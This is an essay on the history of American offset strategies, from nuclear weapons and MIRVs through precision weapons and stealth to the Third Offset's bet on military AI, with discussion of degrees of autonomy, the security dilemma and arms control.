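# Lessons from the Third Offset for military AI competition and arms control

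## What an offset strategy is and how rivals can answer one

An offset strategy is an attempt to make up for a rival's military strength by moving the competition to a field where one is stronger. A country that faces a larger army, for example, looks for a weapon or a way of fighting that reduces the larger army's advantage, instead of raising an equally large army. American defence officials describe three such efforts, which they call the First, Second and Third Offsets. The United States relied on nuclear weapons in the First, in the 1950s, and on precision weapons and stealth in the Second, from the mid-1970s. In the Third, between 2014 and 2018, it tried to gain an edge over China and Russia, mainly through artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous machines.

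Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense who led the Third Offset, explained its reasoning in Brussels in April 2016 (*Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*). He said the United States would not match its opponents "tank for tank, plane for plane, person for person", because doing so costs too much and because democracies should not keep such large standing forces. James Hasik of the National Defense University argued in *Beyond the Third Offset* (2018) that a real offset also requires heavy investment in fields where the United States excels and China does not and cannot. He doubted that AI was such a field.

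Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues (2021) point out in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018*, a RAND Corporation study, that nobody in President Eisenhower's administration spoke of a First Offset. Harold Brown, defense secretary in the late 1970s, described his own policy as an offset, and Hasik counted the word 15 times in one of Brown's annual reports to Congress. The numbered sequence came later, mostly from advocates of the Third Offset who wanted to win support inside the Pentagon. Stephanie O'Sullivan, then a senior intelligence official, told the RAND team that the "myth" of the earlier offsets helped Robert Work inspire people. RAND's historians treat the tidy sequence as a useful narrative and use it themselves because it is concise.

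Work told his Brussels audience that the historical record proved the nuclear threat of the 1950s had been very effective. Gentile and colleagues also have a more serious reservation, which is that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, never invaded Western Europe and so never tested either Cold War offset. Peace in Europe fits equally well with the view that the offsets deterred an attack and the view that Moscow never intended one.

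### Deterrence and cost imposition

Strategists want an offset both to strengthen deterrence and to impose costs on rivals over a long competition, and they often mention these two different aims together. Martinage (2014) hoped for both in *Toward a New Offset Strategy*, a think-tank report published shortly before the Pentagon announced the Third Offset.

Deterrence means persuading a rival's leaders not to attack. A state can deter by denial, lowering the attacker's expected chance of success, or by punishment, threatening to strike things the attacker values. An offset serves deterrence when it restores an advantage that has eroded. This was mainly what Work had in mind. Most American forces are based in the United States, and he feared that China or Russia could win a quick war near its own borders before those forces arrived.

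Cost imposition means making a rival spend money, people or time in a field where it is weak. Andrew Marshall, one of the strategists behind the Second Offset, described the idea in 1972, arguing that if American modernisation could "induce Soviet costs to rise", Moscow would find it harder to keep its competitive position. Brookings' *Winning The Peace Through Cost Imposition* adds the condition that the rival's response must hurt the rival more than it hurts the side that provoked it.

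Mahnken (2017), in *A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers*, suggests planning a long-term competition as three moves. One side acts, with at least a rough idea of how its competitor may respond. The competitor responds, and the first side learns something about it from the timing and form of the response. The first side then makes a counter-move that exploits what it has learned.

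In missile defence, costs can favour the attacker. In 2014 the leaders of the US Air Force wrote that the strategic calculus would change if shooting down a missile cost markedly less than building and launching one. In 2018 Hasik observed that American interceptors often cost more than the missiles they were meant to stop. Every such missile that China added therefore imposed a cost on the United States. Mahnken judged that the United States had also been bearing such costs in the wider competition in recent years.

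The two aims can also conflict. Deterrence succeeds if the rival gives up its plans for war, but cost imposition works only if the rival keeps competing and does it badly. If the rival turns out to be good at the chosen field, its spending makes it stronger, and the side that started the contest has spent money on one it may lose.

### The battle network and where AI can enter it

Both precision weapons and military AI depend on what the Pentagon calls a battle network, which is the set of sensors, communications, command posts and weapons that together find a target, decide on it and strike it. Robert Work explained the concept through the British air defences of 1940. Radar stations and lookouts detected German bombers and reported by telephone to underground command posts, where officers worked out where to mass the fighters. Spitfires and Hurricanes then attacked, supported by anti-aircraft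 guns and barrage balloons. Work called these parts the sensor grid, the command, control, communications and intelligence grid, and the effects grid. In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), he added a grid for logistics and support.

AI can be used at any point in this chain. At the sensor end, software can sort through more images, signals and messages than people can read. Work described an algorithm he had seen in Silicon Valley that searched millions of social media posts and pieced together the movements of a Russian missile battery around the time flight MH17 was shot down over Ukraine. In the command post, software can merge reports into one picture and propose which weapon to use on which target. Software on a drone can keep it on course and recognise its target after jamming has cut the link to its operator.

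In *Defining Autonomy*, from mid-2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, divides the field a little differently, separating AI on the individual machine from the "orchestration" software that coordinates many machines at once. The case for orchestration is partly that it could reduce the number of people needed. A single strike by a small piloted drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of drones a month.

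In *Human-Machine Networks Will Improve Commander Decisions* (2016), a news report of one of his speeches, Work predicted that narrow AI, meaning software built for one kind of task, would spread gradually. He expected the revolutionary step to come later, when a learning network tied all of these narrow tools together and connected sensors to weapons faster.

### Degrees of autonomy

Machines differ widely in how much they may do without a person, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) says people routinely confuse the categories of autonomy. Three cases matter most here.

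In decision support, software finds, sorts or recommends, and a person decides. One example is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon uses for intelligence and targeting. It gives commanders a shared picture of what their sensors have found.

Under supervised autonomy, a machine selects and engages targets by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. Work's example was a defence against 60 incoming missiles. No person could sort them in time, so a human decides to use the system, and the machine then fires as its programmers intended.

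An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* takes this definition from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The nearest example CSIS gives is Russia's V2U drone, which it calls fully autonomous. But CSIS also says that nobody has fielded a machine that can take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without GPS, find the target and choose how to strike it. The V2U may therefore meet the Pentagon's definition and still fall short of what many people imagine an autonomous weapon to be.

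The directive classifies a weapon by who picks its target. A "fire and forget" missile steers itself, but it counts as semi-autonomous because a person has chosen what it should hit.

This makes the boundary hard to see from outside. According to Just Security, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous. An inspector who examined such a weapon could learn what it can do, but not what orders its users follow. CSIS adds that software that assigns targets to a whole fleet of drones might soon select and engage targets as the directive defines those terms, although people wouldn't normally call it a weapon. CSIS wants the Pentagon to include such software in the definition. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive.

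Official assurances about human control also need careful reading, because American policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons. Work promised in Brussels that humans would always make the decisions on lethal force. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the Congressional Research Service says does not mean manual control of a weapon. A commander can meet the requirement by deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon.

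### Four answers open to a rival

A rival that faces an offset can copy it, counter it, pursue a different approach or seek an agreement. Most rivals do more than one at the same time.

Emulation means acquiring similar weapons, organisation or methods. By early 2017 Work thought that China and Russia had very nearly caught up with the United States in building large battle networks and in how far they could fire guided weapons. He called such competitors "fast followers" and expected more of them, because most of the important technology now came from commercial firms that sell worldwide. Matt Turpin, a Pentagon official, told the RAND team that the United States had once blocked exports of Teddy Ruxpin, a talking toy bear, to the Soviet Union because Soviet engineers might have learned from its electronics. By the mid-2010s, he said, no such ban could work, because the Chinese would be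 supplying the components.

Countermeasures aim to make the rival's system fail. In his interview with Eliason, Work said that China and Russia had also spent heavily on ways to disable American battle networks through cyberattack, electronic warfare and anti-satellite weapons. The equivalent in 1940 would have been to blind the radar and cut the telephone lines. Countermeasures appeal to a weaker side because it does not have to build a network as good as the one it attacks.

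Before the First World War, Germany largely followed Britain in building battleships instead of taking a different path. Britain's launch of the battleship *Dreadnought* in 1906 made every other battleship obsolescent, including Britain's own, and so gave Germany some hope of catching up. Germany built a battle fleet that spent most of the war in port. In Hasik's telling, it underinvested in submarines, the weapon that could have offset British sea power. The *Dreadnought* also shows that a country that innovates may wipe out its own lead.

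A rival's response can be partly emulation and partly a different path. China's missiles and air defences, which the Pentagon calls anti-access/area denial, use guided weapons much as the United States does, but their purpose is to keep American forces at a distance. Mahnken interprets them as an attempt to shake Washington's confidence in its whole approach to projecting power. Similar weapons do not prove that one country copied another. Two militaries that buy from the same commercial industry may independently adopt the same drone, so a claim of emulation needs evidence from timing, documents or the planners themselves.

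The remaining option is agreed restraint, in which the rivals accept limits together. Limits on one kind of weapon can help shift the competition to another. Gentile and colleagues recount that treaties limiting nuclear arsenals made it more important to deter a Soviet attack by conventional means, which was one of the pressures behind the Second Offset.

### The security dilemma, arms control and confidence-building

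A security dilemma arises when steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe and respond in kind, even if neither wants war. Work insisted in Brussels that the United States was planning for peace and wanted "overmatching capabilities" to make war extremely unlikely. A planner in Moscow or Beijing can observe the capabilities but has to guess at the intention. The United States may respond to its rivals in the same way. The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials have said competitors might compel the United States to develop autonomous weapons by developing their own.

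If one side really does mean to seize territory, the arms race is not a security dilemma, because reassurance will not stop that side and restraint may encourage it. Work warned that Russia and China were developing weapons and ways of war meant to achieve their aims before the United States and its allies could respond. He argued that a shrinking American lead would weaken deterrence and make crises less stable. Benjamin Jensen of the Marine Corps University, whom Hasik cites, worried that the Third Offset itself could bring instability. Hasik's own reasoning supports that worry, since autonomous systems may improve the odds of a successful first strike if they speed up decisions in battle. Much depends on whether a weapon helps forces survive a surprise attack, which gives both sides more time to think, or rewards whoever shoots first, which gives them less.

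Governments can use two main kinds of agreement to manage these dangers. Arms control agreements limit the possession, testing, deployment or use of weapons. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines, advance notice of exercises or shared rules of conduct, lower the risk of misunderstanding without changing the forces themselves.

In Brussels, Work described how Russian aircraft had just flown very low and fast past an American destroyer, the USS *Donald Cook*. He asked whether, if one had crashed, the Russians would have believed that the ship had not shot it down. A confidence-building measure, such as a rule on how close the aircraft may come, would reduce that danger without requiring either country to give up any planes or ships.

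The same distinction applies to military AI. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations want a pre-emptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which would be arms control. In November 2023 the US State Department issued a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed a year later. The declaration is closer to a confidence-building measure, since it sets out good conduct without requiring states to give up any weapons. A ban is much more demanding, because a state that gives up a weapon wants proof that its rivals have done the same. That proof may be hard to get for autonomous weapons, since the difference between a banned weapon and a permitted one may lie in a line of software or a standing order.

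## Nuclear weapons as the First Offset

In October 1953 the Eisenhower administration decided to counter the larger Soviet army mainly with nuclear weapons. The National Security Council (1953) explained why in a secret paper, NSC 162/2. Historians call the resulting policy the New Look.

The Council wanted the United States to meet the Soviet threat without seriously weakening its own economy, and these aims were hard to reconcile. According to Gentile and colleagues, the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many ground troops as the United States and its main allies in Western Europe. The Council judged that NATO could inflict heavy losses on an attacker but could not stop a full-scale attack from overrunning Western Europe. Eisenhower thought that tripling American forces there would cripple the economy, and the European allies could not or would not pay much more. The federal government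 had just run a deficit of $9.4 billion, with tax rates near their Second World War peak.

Nuclear weapons seemed to offer protection at a lower cost. NSC 162/2 emphasized forces that could inflict "massive retaliatory damage". If Soviet troops invaded Western Europe, American bombers would devastate the Soviet Union. This threat of massive retaliation was deterrence by punishment. In a war, the United States would consider nuclear weapons "as available for use as other munitions", a policy the National Security Council did not want published without further discussion.

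The president's military advisers resisted, according to the National Security Council (1953) minutes for 29 October. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, wanted a posture that would "include" emphasis on retaliation, so that other forces could still claim funding. Admiral Robert Carney warned against putting "all our eggs in one basket". Eisenhower overruled them, saying that deterring a war mattered even more than winning one and that no other deterrent compared with retaliatory power. He refused to have the Chiefs' dissent recorded.

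The National Security Council expected the policy to weaken once the United States and the Soviet Union both had plenty of bombs and the means to deliver them. Neither country would be able to prevent retaliation, and the resulting stalemate would make the threat of general war less useful against smaller attacks. About a year later, in a draft replacement for NSC 162/2, the Council's *Basic National Security Policy*, officials were already warning that the Soviet Union was approaching "nuclear plenty".

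### How the advantage wore away

The American monopoly had ended before the New Look began. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the United States. The Council estimated that by 1953 the Soviets could seriously damage American territory, though their bomber crews would have to fly one-way missions. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) ahead of the United States.

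For some years after that, the Soviet Union still lacked a force that could survive an American first strike. The Russian specialists Alexey Arbatov and Vladimir Dvorkin trace the build-up in *The Lure and Pitfalls of MIRVs* (Krepon, Wheeler and Mason, eds., 2016). The first generation of Soviet ICBMs numbered only 20 or 30, were vulnerable at their launch sites and took hours to prepare. Pentagon planners in the early 1960s intended to destroy them before they could fire. By 1964, however, the Soviet Union had about 100 missiles in silos (hardened underground launchers), and by 1967 it had about 800. It was also building a large class of submarines that could keep missiles at sea permanently.

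The speed of the Soviet buildup surprised Washington. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) cites a draft memorandum of December 1966 in which Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, projected that the Soviet Union would have no more than about 550 ICBM launchers in mid-1968. In September 1967, 14 years after NSC 162/2, McNamara publicly acknowledged that the Soviet Union could still destroy the United States after an all-out American first strike.

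The American build-up probably hastened the Soviet one. The United States had 12 ICBMs and two missile submarines in January 1961, and 1,054 ICBMs and 41 submarines by late 1967. Arbatov and Dvorkin describe Soviet programmes from the early 1960s as attempts to catch up after each American jump. The evidence that the Soviets were emulating the United States is largely the timing, because Soviet leaders did not have to justify their weapons to a parliament or to allies, and they produced no documents like the American ones explaining what the missiles were for.

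Massive retaliation lost credibility while the United States still led in weapons. By the end of the 1950s, many American officials and officers doubted that a president would start a nuclear war over anything less than a major attack. Europeans worried as well, because they would probably suffer the most in a nuclear exchange.

The US Army tried to adapt by reorganising. Its chief of staff, General Maxwell Taylor, pushed through the Pentomic Division, a new structure for fighting on a nuclear battlefield, which would also give the Army a part in a nuclear war. Officers soon found fault with it because the doctrine relied on technology the Army had not yet fielded and the structure gave commanders too many subordinate units to control. By the early 1960s the Army had gone back to more conventional divisions, having acquired nuclear weapons without finding a workable way to organise troops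 around them.

Before becoming president in 1961, John F. Kennedy had criticised the New Look for leaving presidents few choices short of nuclear war. The war plan he inherited called for a single wave of 1,850 bombers to drop about 4,700 nuclear bombs on every listed target, including cities. McNamara's staff replaced it with five options that treated Soviet forces and Soviet cities as separate targets. Kennedy also brought Taylor back from retirement to chair the Joint Chiefs, and together they argued for Flexible Response, a strategy of being able to answer aggression at every level. Gentile and colleagues note that critics of the New Look may have overstated their case, since Eisenhower had supported coups in Iran and Guatemala without any nuclear threat. They add that the new flexibility let the United States take its first small steps into the Vietnam War.

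### Several warheads on one missile

In the mid-1960s the two nuclear forces seemed to be settling into a balance. The United States then found a way to add warheads without adding missiles. A multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle (MIRV) is one of several warheads that a single missile can send to different targets. The missile's upper stage has its own guidance computer and small rocket engines, and it releases the warheads one by one towards targets that may be hundreds of kilometres apart. Earlier missiles with several warheads could only scatter them around one target.

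President Johnson authorised the American programme in January 1965, partly because the United States expected the Soviet Union to build a large anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which many warheads arriving together could overwhelm. The Soviet Union built only a limited system around Moscow, which Arbatov and Dvorkin say entered service in 1974.

Cost was another reason for MIRVs. McNamara had capped the Minuteman force, the main American ICBM, at 1,000 missiles, and MIRVs increased the number of warheads without exceeding the cap. Melvin Laird, defence secretary under President Nixon, later called them the only feasible response to the Soviet build-up because many members of Congress were hostile to defence spending. Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016), a blog post by the arms control analyst Michael Krepon, quotes Laird and adds that the Soviet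 Union was then producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year.

Brendan Green and Austin Long, also writing in Krepon and colleagues, conclude that successive administrations pursued MIRVs and greater accuracy mainly because they feared how Moscow and the NATO allies would interpret American restraint. Pressure from the arms lobby seems a weaker explanation, since parts of the Air Force resisted MIRVs at first. They preferred large warheads and wanted more missiles, and MIRVs weakened the case for both.

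The first American test took place in August 1968. Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each became operational in June 1970, and in March 1971 a submarine went on patrol with missiles that carried about ten warheads each.

Suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. An attacker who fires everything destroys 500 silos and has no missiles left, while the defender still has 500 with which to retaliate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* gives this as the reason neither side wanted to strike first in the 1950s and 1960s.

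Now suppose that each missile carries three warheads. Destroying all 1,000 silos still takes 2,000 warheads, but 667 missiles can carry them. The attacker keeps 333 missiles with 999 warheads, and the defender has no land-based missiles left. In general, a missile with *m* warheads can destroy *m*/2 silos, so striking first gives the attacker an advantage when *m* is greater than two. The two forces start out equal in both cases, but with MIRVs each side has reason to fire first in a crisis and to fear that the other will.

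The calculation leaves out bombers and submarines, and it assumes accurate warheads and a defender who doesn't launch before being hit. American submarines at sea remained safe, so Arbatov and Dvorkin think a disarming Soviet strike was never feasible. From the mid-1970s, the Soviet Union prepared to launch its missiles on warning of an attack, before they could be destroyed. This protected the missiles, but a false alarm could then start a war.

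### Why the 1972 agreements left MIRVs alone

Satellites and radar could detect a MIRV flight test, but not how many warheads a missile carried once it was in its silo. The simplest ban would therefore have stopped testing before either side had finished. But by June 1969 the United States had already carried out seven tests and planned 21 more within a year.

Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), proposed that month that both countries "stop where we are" by freezing the number of launchers and giving up both MIRVs and ABM systems. The Joint Chiefs objected that a moratorium meant trusting an unpredictable adversary. Nixon forbade Smith to present the plan. According to Kieninger's archival research, Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, hoped to recover nuclear superiority through technology.

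Congress kept pressing for a ban on MIRVs, and in April 1970 the White House offered one that it expected Moscow to refuse. The offer prohibited testing and deployment but allowed production, and it required inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet delegation responded by proposing a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing and had no inspections. Each proposal suited the side that made it, because the United States had nearly finished its tests and the Soviet Union had not begun. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, recalled Kissinger joking that the Soviets were very smart to suggest banning something they did not have. Arms Control Wonk's *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (2009) quotes this account and adds that the American conditions were harsher than Dobrynin remembered, since they included dismantling early-warning radars.

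Inspectors were probably unnecessary, since a presidential advisory committee under John McCloy and Kissinger's own scientific advisers both concluded that American intelligence could monitor a MIRV ban without them. Krepon infers that the real obstacle was that both Moscow and Washington wanted freedom of action. Nobody knows whether the Soviet leaders would have accepted a serious offer. William Hyland, who worked for Kissinger, called the refusal to ban MIRVs the key decision in the history of the first SALT agreement, but he doubted that Nixon could have imposed a ban on the Pentagon and then persuaded the Soviets to agree.

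### The Soviet Union catches up again

In June 1972 Kissinger told senators that the American lead in warheads would last through the five years of the agreement, even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs. The Soviet government had already approved a MIRVed missile in 1969. By Kieninger's account, it began flight tests in the summer of 1973 and deployed the missiles in 1974, though Arbatov and Dvorkin date the deployment to 1975. Smith's agency had predicted in 1969 that heavy Soviet missiles could carry eight warheads by 1978, and the Soviet Union reached that capability about three years early.

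The table lists these dates alongside earlier steps. All the dates except those of the atomic tests come from Krepon and colleagues, but for Soviet land-based MIRVs the table also gives Kieninger's earlier date.

| Step | United States | Soviet Union | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | 1945 | 1949 | 4 years |
| Nuclear-powered submarines built to keep missiles on constant patrol | by 1961 | by 1967 | about 6 years |
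| Several warheads scattered around one target | 1964 | 1971 | 7 years |
| MIRVs on land | 1970 | 1974 or 1975 | 4 to 5 years |
| MIRVs at sea | 1971 | 1977 | 6 years |

The Soviet Union lagged in solid fuel and in making warheads small, so instead of copying American designs it built very large liquid-fuelled missiles, which turned out to have room for more warheads. According to the official Department of Defense history, a couple of hundred such missiles, if accurate, could have wiped out the American land-based force. The figure is plausible, since destroying 1,054 silos with two warheads each would take 2,108 warheads, which 211 missiles could carry at ten warheads per missile.

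Domestic rivalry also drove the Soviet programme. Two design bureaus, each with powerful patrons, developed competing lighter missiles with MIRVs. The leadership planned to choose one after flight tests but deployed both. American restraint might therefore have slowed the Soviet programme without stopping it.

The United States doubled its strategic warheads to almost 10,000 between 1970 and 1978, and its land-based missiles became less secure. Kissinger quickly changed his view of MIRVs. In March 1973 he told a colleague that without limits on Soviet MIRVs "it's a first strike world again", and in 1974 he told reporters he wished he had thought through "the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully". In 1983 he wrote in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that MIRVs had "doomed the SALT approach". He explained that the administration had doubted the Soviets could soon make their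 missiles accurate enough to threaten American silos, and that MIRVs were the only offensive programme with funding. Krepon is sceptical of this regret because Kissinger had described the coming danger to American silos in a July 1970 memorandum to Nixon.

### What the two governments did agree

In 1953 the National Security Council assumed that any control of nuclear weapons would require international inspection, which it thought would be extremely difficult amid so much distrust. The agreements that followed mostly avoided this problem by regulating things each side could observe for itself.

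The first agreements came in 1963, a decade after the New Look and soon after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a confidence-building measure that needed no verification, since each side could tell whether the line worked. That year's test ban treaty prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. It allowed underground tests because they were harder to distinguish from earthquakes. Neither agreement reduced an arsenal, and the United States was still far ahead. When Johnson proposed a freeze on strategic weapons in 1964, the Soviet Union refused because it would have made the American lead permanent. Kieninger finds that Soviet leaders wanted to negotiate limits only after they had reached parity.

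They had roughly done so by May 1972, when Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow. The ABM Treaty allowed each country two missile defence sites, one around its capital and one around a missile field. Such sites need large radars and launchers, which satellites can photograph. It also helped that neither side had yet built an extensive defence. The Soviet Union wanted to avoid a costly race, and the American system had survived in the Senate by a single vote.

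The SALT Interim Agreement limited missile launchers for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union 1,607 ICBMs and 740 submarine missiles, and the United States 1,054 ICBMs and 656 submarine missiles. Each side could count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and American planners had earlier used the same kind of satellite to find targets. But because the agreement limited only launchers, both sides could still add warheads. An official American estimate of June 1972 put the totals at about 5,900 warheads for the United States and 3,700 for the Soviet Union, although the United States had fewer missiles.

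The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit MIRVs only when both had them or were about to. In 1974, Brezhnev and President Ford agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed launchers for each country, and the 1979 SALT II treaty kept broadly the same terms. To make the limit verifiable, the negotiators counted a missile as MIRVed if either side had tested that type with MIRVs, regardless of what the missile actually carried.

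In 1993 the United States and Russia signed a treaty banning MIRVs on land-based missiles, but it never took effect. Peterson (2016) reports in *The Second Coming of MIRVs* that the Obama administration eventually reduced each Minuteman III to one warhead to weaken the incentive to strike first. Russia did not follow, and in 2016 Arbatov and Dvorkin wrote that land-based missiles with MIRVs still carried most of its strategic warheads.

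## Precision weapons and stealth as the Second Offset

By the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had so many nuclear weapons that few people believed an American president would answer an invasion of Western Europe with a nuclear attack. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Second Offset* (2016) places the tipping point in 1978, when the Soviet stockpile of 25,393 warheads of all kinds passed the American stockpile of 24,243. Harold Brown told Congress in 1979 that the Soviet capacity for a nuclear offensive already exceeded the American one. Gentile and colleagues note that analysts still debate whether he was right. Either way, allied governments were losing confidence in the American threat. If each side's nuclear weapons deterred the other from using its own, the Warsaw Pact's larger conventional forces would matter again.

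The October 1973 war between Israel and its Arab neighbours gave American officers an idea of what a conventional war in Europe might be like. Both sides fought with the kinds of tanks, aircraft and missiles that NATO and the Warsaw Pact would use. They mobilised quickly, and casualties in armoured units reached 50 percent. In both world wars, the protection of an ocean had given the United States time to raise and equip large armies, but a war as fast as the one in 1973 might be decided before it could do so again.

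### Accuracy in place of numbers

In 1973 the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, and the Defense Nuclear Agency began a study called the Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program, a name the Pentagon revived in 2014. They wanted to find out how far very accurate conventional weapons could take over jobs assigned to nuclear ones. Accuracy mattered because a conventional warhead has to hit its target or come very close, while a nuclear warhead can miss by hundreds of metres and still destroy it. The defence website War on the Rocks credits the study with identifying most of what followed, including satellite navigation, battlefield sensors and "smart" munitions.

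There was already good evidence from Vietnam that laser-guided bombs worked. American aircraft had attacked the Thanh Hoa Bridge 871 times without destroying it before laser-guided bombs brought it down in 1972. An aircraft's crew points a low-power laser at the target, and the bomb steers towards the reflected light. Watts (2007), in *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks*, reports that nearly half of these bombs hit from the first combat trials in 1968, and that they typically landed within 10 to 15 feet of the aim point. Yet the US Air Force did not make them central to its strike forces until 1991. One reason was that the laser needed clear air, and Europe is often cloudy. Watts thinks culture mattered too, because fighter pilots took pride in their skill at dive-bombing and found reasons to overlook a bomb that made the skill less important.

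Stealth addressed the separate problem of getting an aircraft close enough to attack. Designers shaped and coated a stealth aircraft so that it reflected very little energy back to the radar. Each radar could then detect the aircraft only at short range, which left gaps between stations that a pilot could fly through. The F-117 attack aircraft entered service in 1983, and the B-2 bomber followed in the 1990s.

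William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, made the public case for the policy in his February 1978 statement to Congress, *The FY 1979 Department of Defense Program for Research, Development, and Acquisition* (Perry, 1978). He said that Soviet military spending was about 40 percent higher than American spending. The figure came from the CIA, which estimated what the Soviet effort would have cost the United States. This method tends to exaggerate Soviet spending because it prices Soviet conscripts at American wages. But Perry also noted that the Soviet Union was building tanks, tactical aircraft and intercontinental missiles several times as fast as the United States and had deployed about twice as much modern equipment. The 3 percent annual budget growth he was asking for would only keep the gap from widening.

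Perry proposed to compete by using America's advantages in allies, industry and technology. NATO's combined economies were almost three times as large as the Warsaw Pact's, although four or five allies often wasted money by each building its own version of the same weapon. He thought precision-guided weapons were the technology that offered the most military effect for the money. The United States could use them to deter war without competing "tank for tank, missile for missile", a phrase that Robert Work echoed in Brussels 38 years later. Perry wanted American forces to be able to see every important target on the battlefield, hit any target they could see, and destroy any target they could hit. Much of this would work with existing guns and aircraft, since an ordinary howitzer can fire a guided shell.

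### An attack on the second echelon

The Soviet army planned to attack in waves, or echelons. The first echelon would try to break through NATO's front, and fresh divisions behind it would advance through the gap. NATO could hold the front for longer if it destroyed those divisions before they arrived, but in the 1970s the only non-nuclear way to do so was to send manned aircraft over Soviet air defences. In 1978 DARPA began Assault Breaker, a programme to attack the divisions with missiles launched from NATO's side of the line.

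Congress's audit office described how the attack would work in GAO's *Decisions To Be Made In Charting Future Of DOD's Assault Breaker* (1981):

1. An aircraft with a powerful radar circles behind NATO's front and surveys an area deep in enemy territory.
2. The aircraft sends its radar data to a ground station, where operators process the data and look for moving columns.
3. A commander studies the possible targets and decides which to attack.
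4. The radar tracks the chosen column, and launchers on the ground fire missiles at it. In the Air Force's version, a bomber such as the B-52 launches them.
5. The column keeps moving while the missiles are in the air, so the radar follows both and sends the missiles new positions.
6. Each missile opens above the column and releases a batch of submunitions, which are small self-guided weapons. Each submunition finds a vehicle, flies to it and detonates.

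This battle network already involved a little autonomy, because a person chose the column but the submunition chose the tank.

Pentagon officials believed that Assault Breaker could destroy enough vehicles in a few hours to stop the reinforcements from exploiting a breakthrough. GAO was much less sure. The radar under development could not tell armoured vehicles from less valuable ones, and an Army and Air Force working group thought this might jeopardise the whole idea. The Soviet Union would certainly try to jam the radar or shoot down the aircraft carrying it. The preliminary estimate of $5.3 billion covered only the two sectors of the front that American corps defended, and it assumed five radars, although early Pentagon analyses suggested that many more would be needed. Ownership was also an awkward question, since under one proposal the Air Force would run the radar and the Army would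 fire the missiles.

The services never fielded Assault Breaker as a single system, but other programmes built on its parts. The radar led to the JSTARS surveillance aircraft, partly through Tacit Blue, a secret stealthy test aircraft that made 135 flights before its programme ended in 1985. The missile work contributed to ATACMS, a missile the Army launches from the ground. JSTARS and ATACMS were still new or experimental when the Gulf War began.

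Army doctrine developed alongside the hardware. In March 1981 General Donn Starry, who ran the Army's training and doctrine command, argued for fighting the enemy's first echelon and follow-on forces at the same time, according to the Field Artillery Journal (1981). AirLand Battle, the doctrine the Army published in 1982, combined attacks deep in the enemy's rear with fast manoeuvre at the front and depended on close cooperation with the Air Force. NATO could not retreat and wear the attackers down, since that would have meant fighting across most of West Germany. Gentile and colleagues stress that AirLand Battle, unlike the Pentomic Division of the 1950s, relied on sensors and weapons that engineers had already shown to work.

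### Soviet theory and Soviet costs

Stealth shows how Andrew Marshall's idea of raising Soviet costs might work. The Soviet Union had spent heavily on air defence radars, and an aircraft that could fly between them undetected would force it to replace much of that investment or accept that the radars no longer protected it. Replacement would be especially hard in electronics. Perry told Congress that the Pentagon had bought more than half of the integrated circuits sold in 1965 and now bought only 7 percent. Commercial customers were therefore paying for most of the research, and American weapon designers could use the results. Soviet designers had no comparable civilian market.

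Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, became the best-known advocate of the idea that new electronics were bringing about a "military-technical revolution". Soviet theorists expected precision munitions, wide-area sensors and automated command to combine into a "reconnaissance-strike complex", roughly what the Pentagon calls a battle network. In May 1984 Ogarkov told the Soviet army's newspaper that the effects of such conventional weapons were approaching those of weapons of mass destruction. He lost his post that September, and historians often link his removal to his demands for more spending on advanced weapons.

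Work liked to tell a more dramatic version, which Air & Space Forces Magazine repeats. He said the General Staff ran its models in 1984, found that the new Western weapons would match tactical nuclear weapons, and concluded "Game over". Watts confirms that Soviet theorists had made the comparison with nuclear weapons by the early 1980s. But the "Game over" conclusion rests on Work's word, and he told the story while promoting the Third Offset. If the story is right, the Soviets were deterred by weapons that barely existed, since in 1984 NATO could not yet have carried out the attack described above.

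The Soviet Union never built a network to match the theory. It had taken only about five years to follow the United States in putting several warheads on one missile, but a warhead is a single device that one design bureau can develop. A reconnaissance-strike complex needs satellites, radars, computers, data links and large stocks of guided munitions to work together. Other countries had the same trouble. Watts wrote in 2007 that such complexes had proved much harder and more expensive to copy than Germany's armoured divisions had been between 1939 and 1945. His example was the Global Positioning System (GPS), which cost so much to maintain that only the United States had kept up worldwide satellite navigation of that quality.

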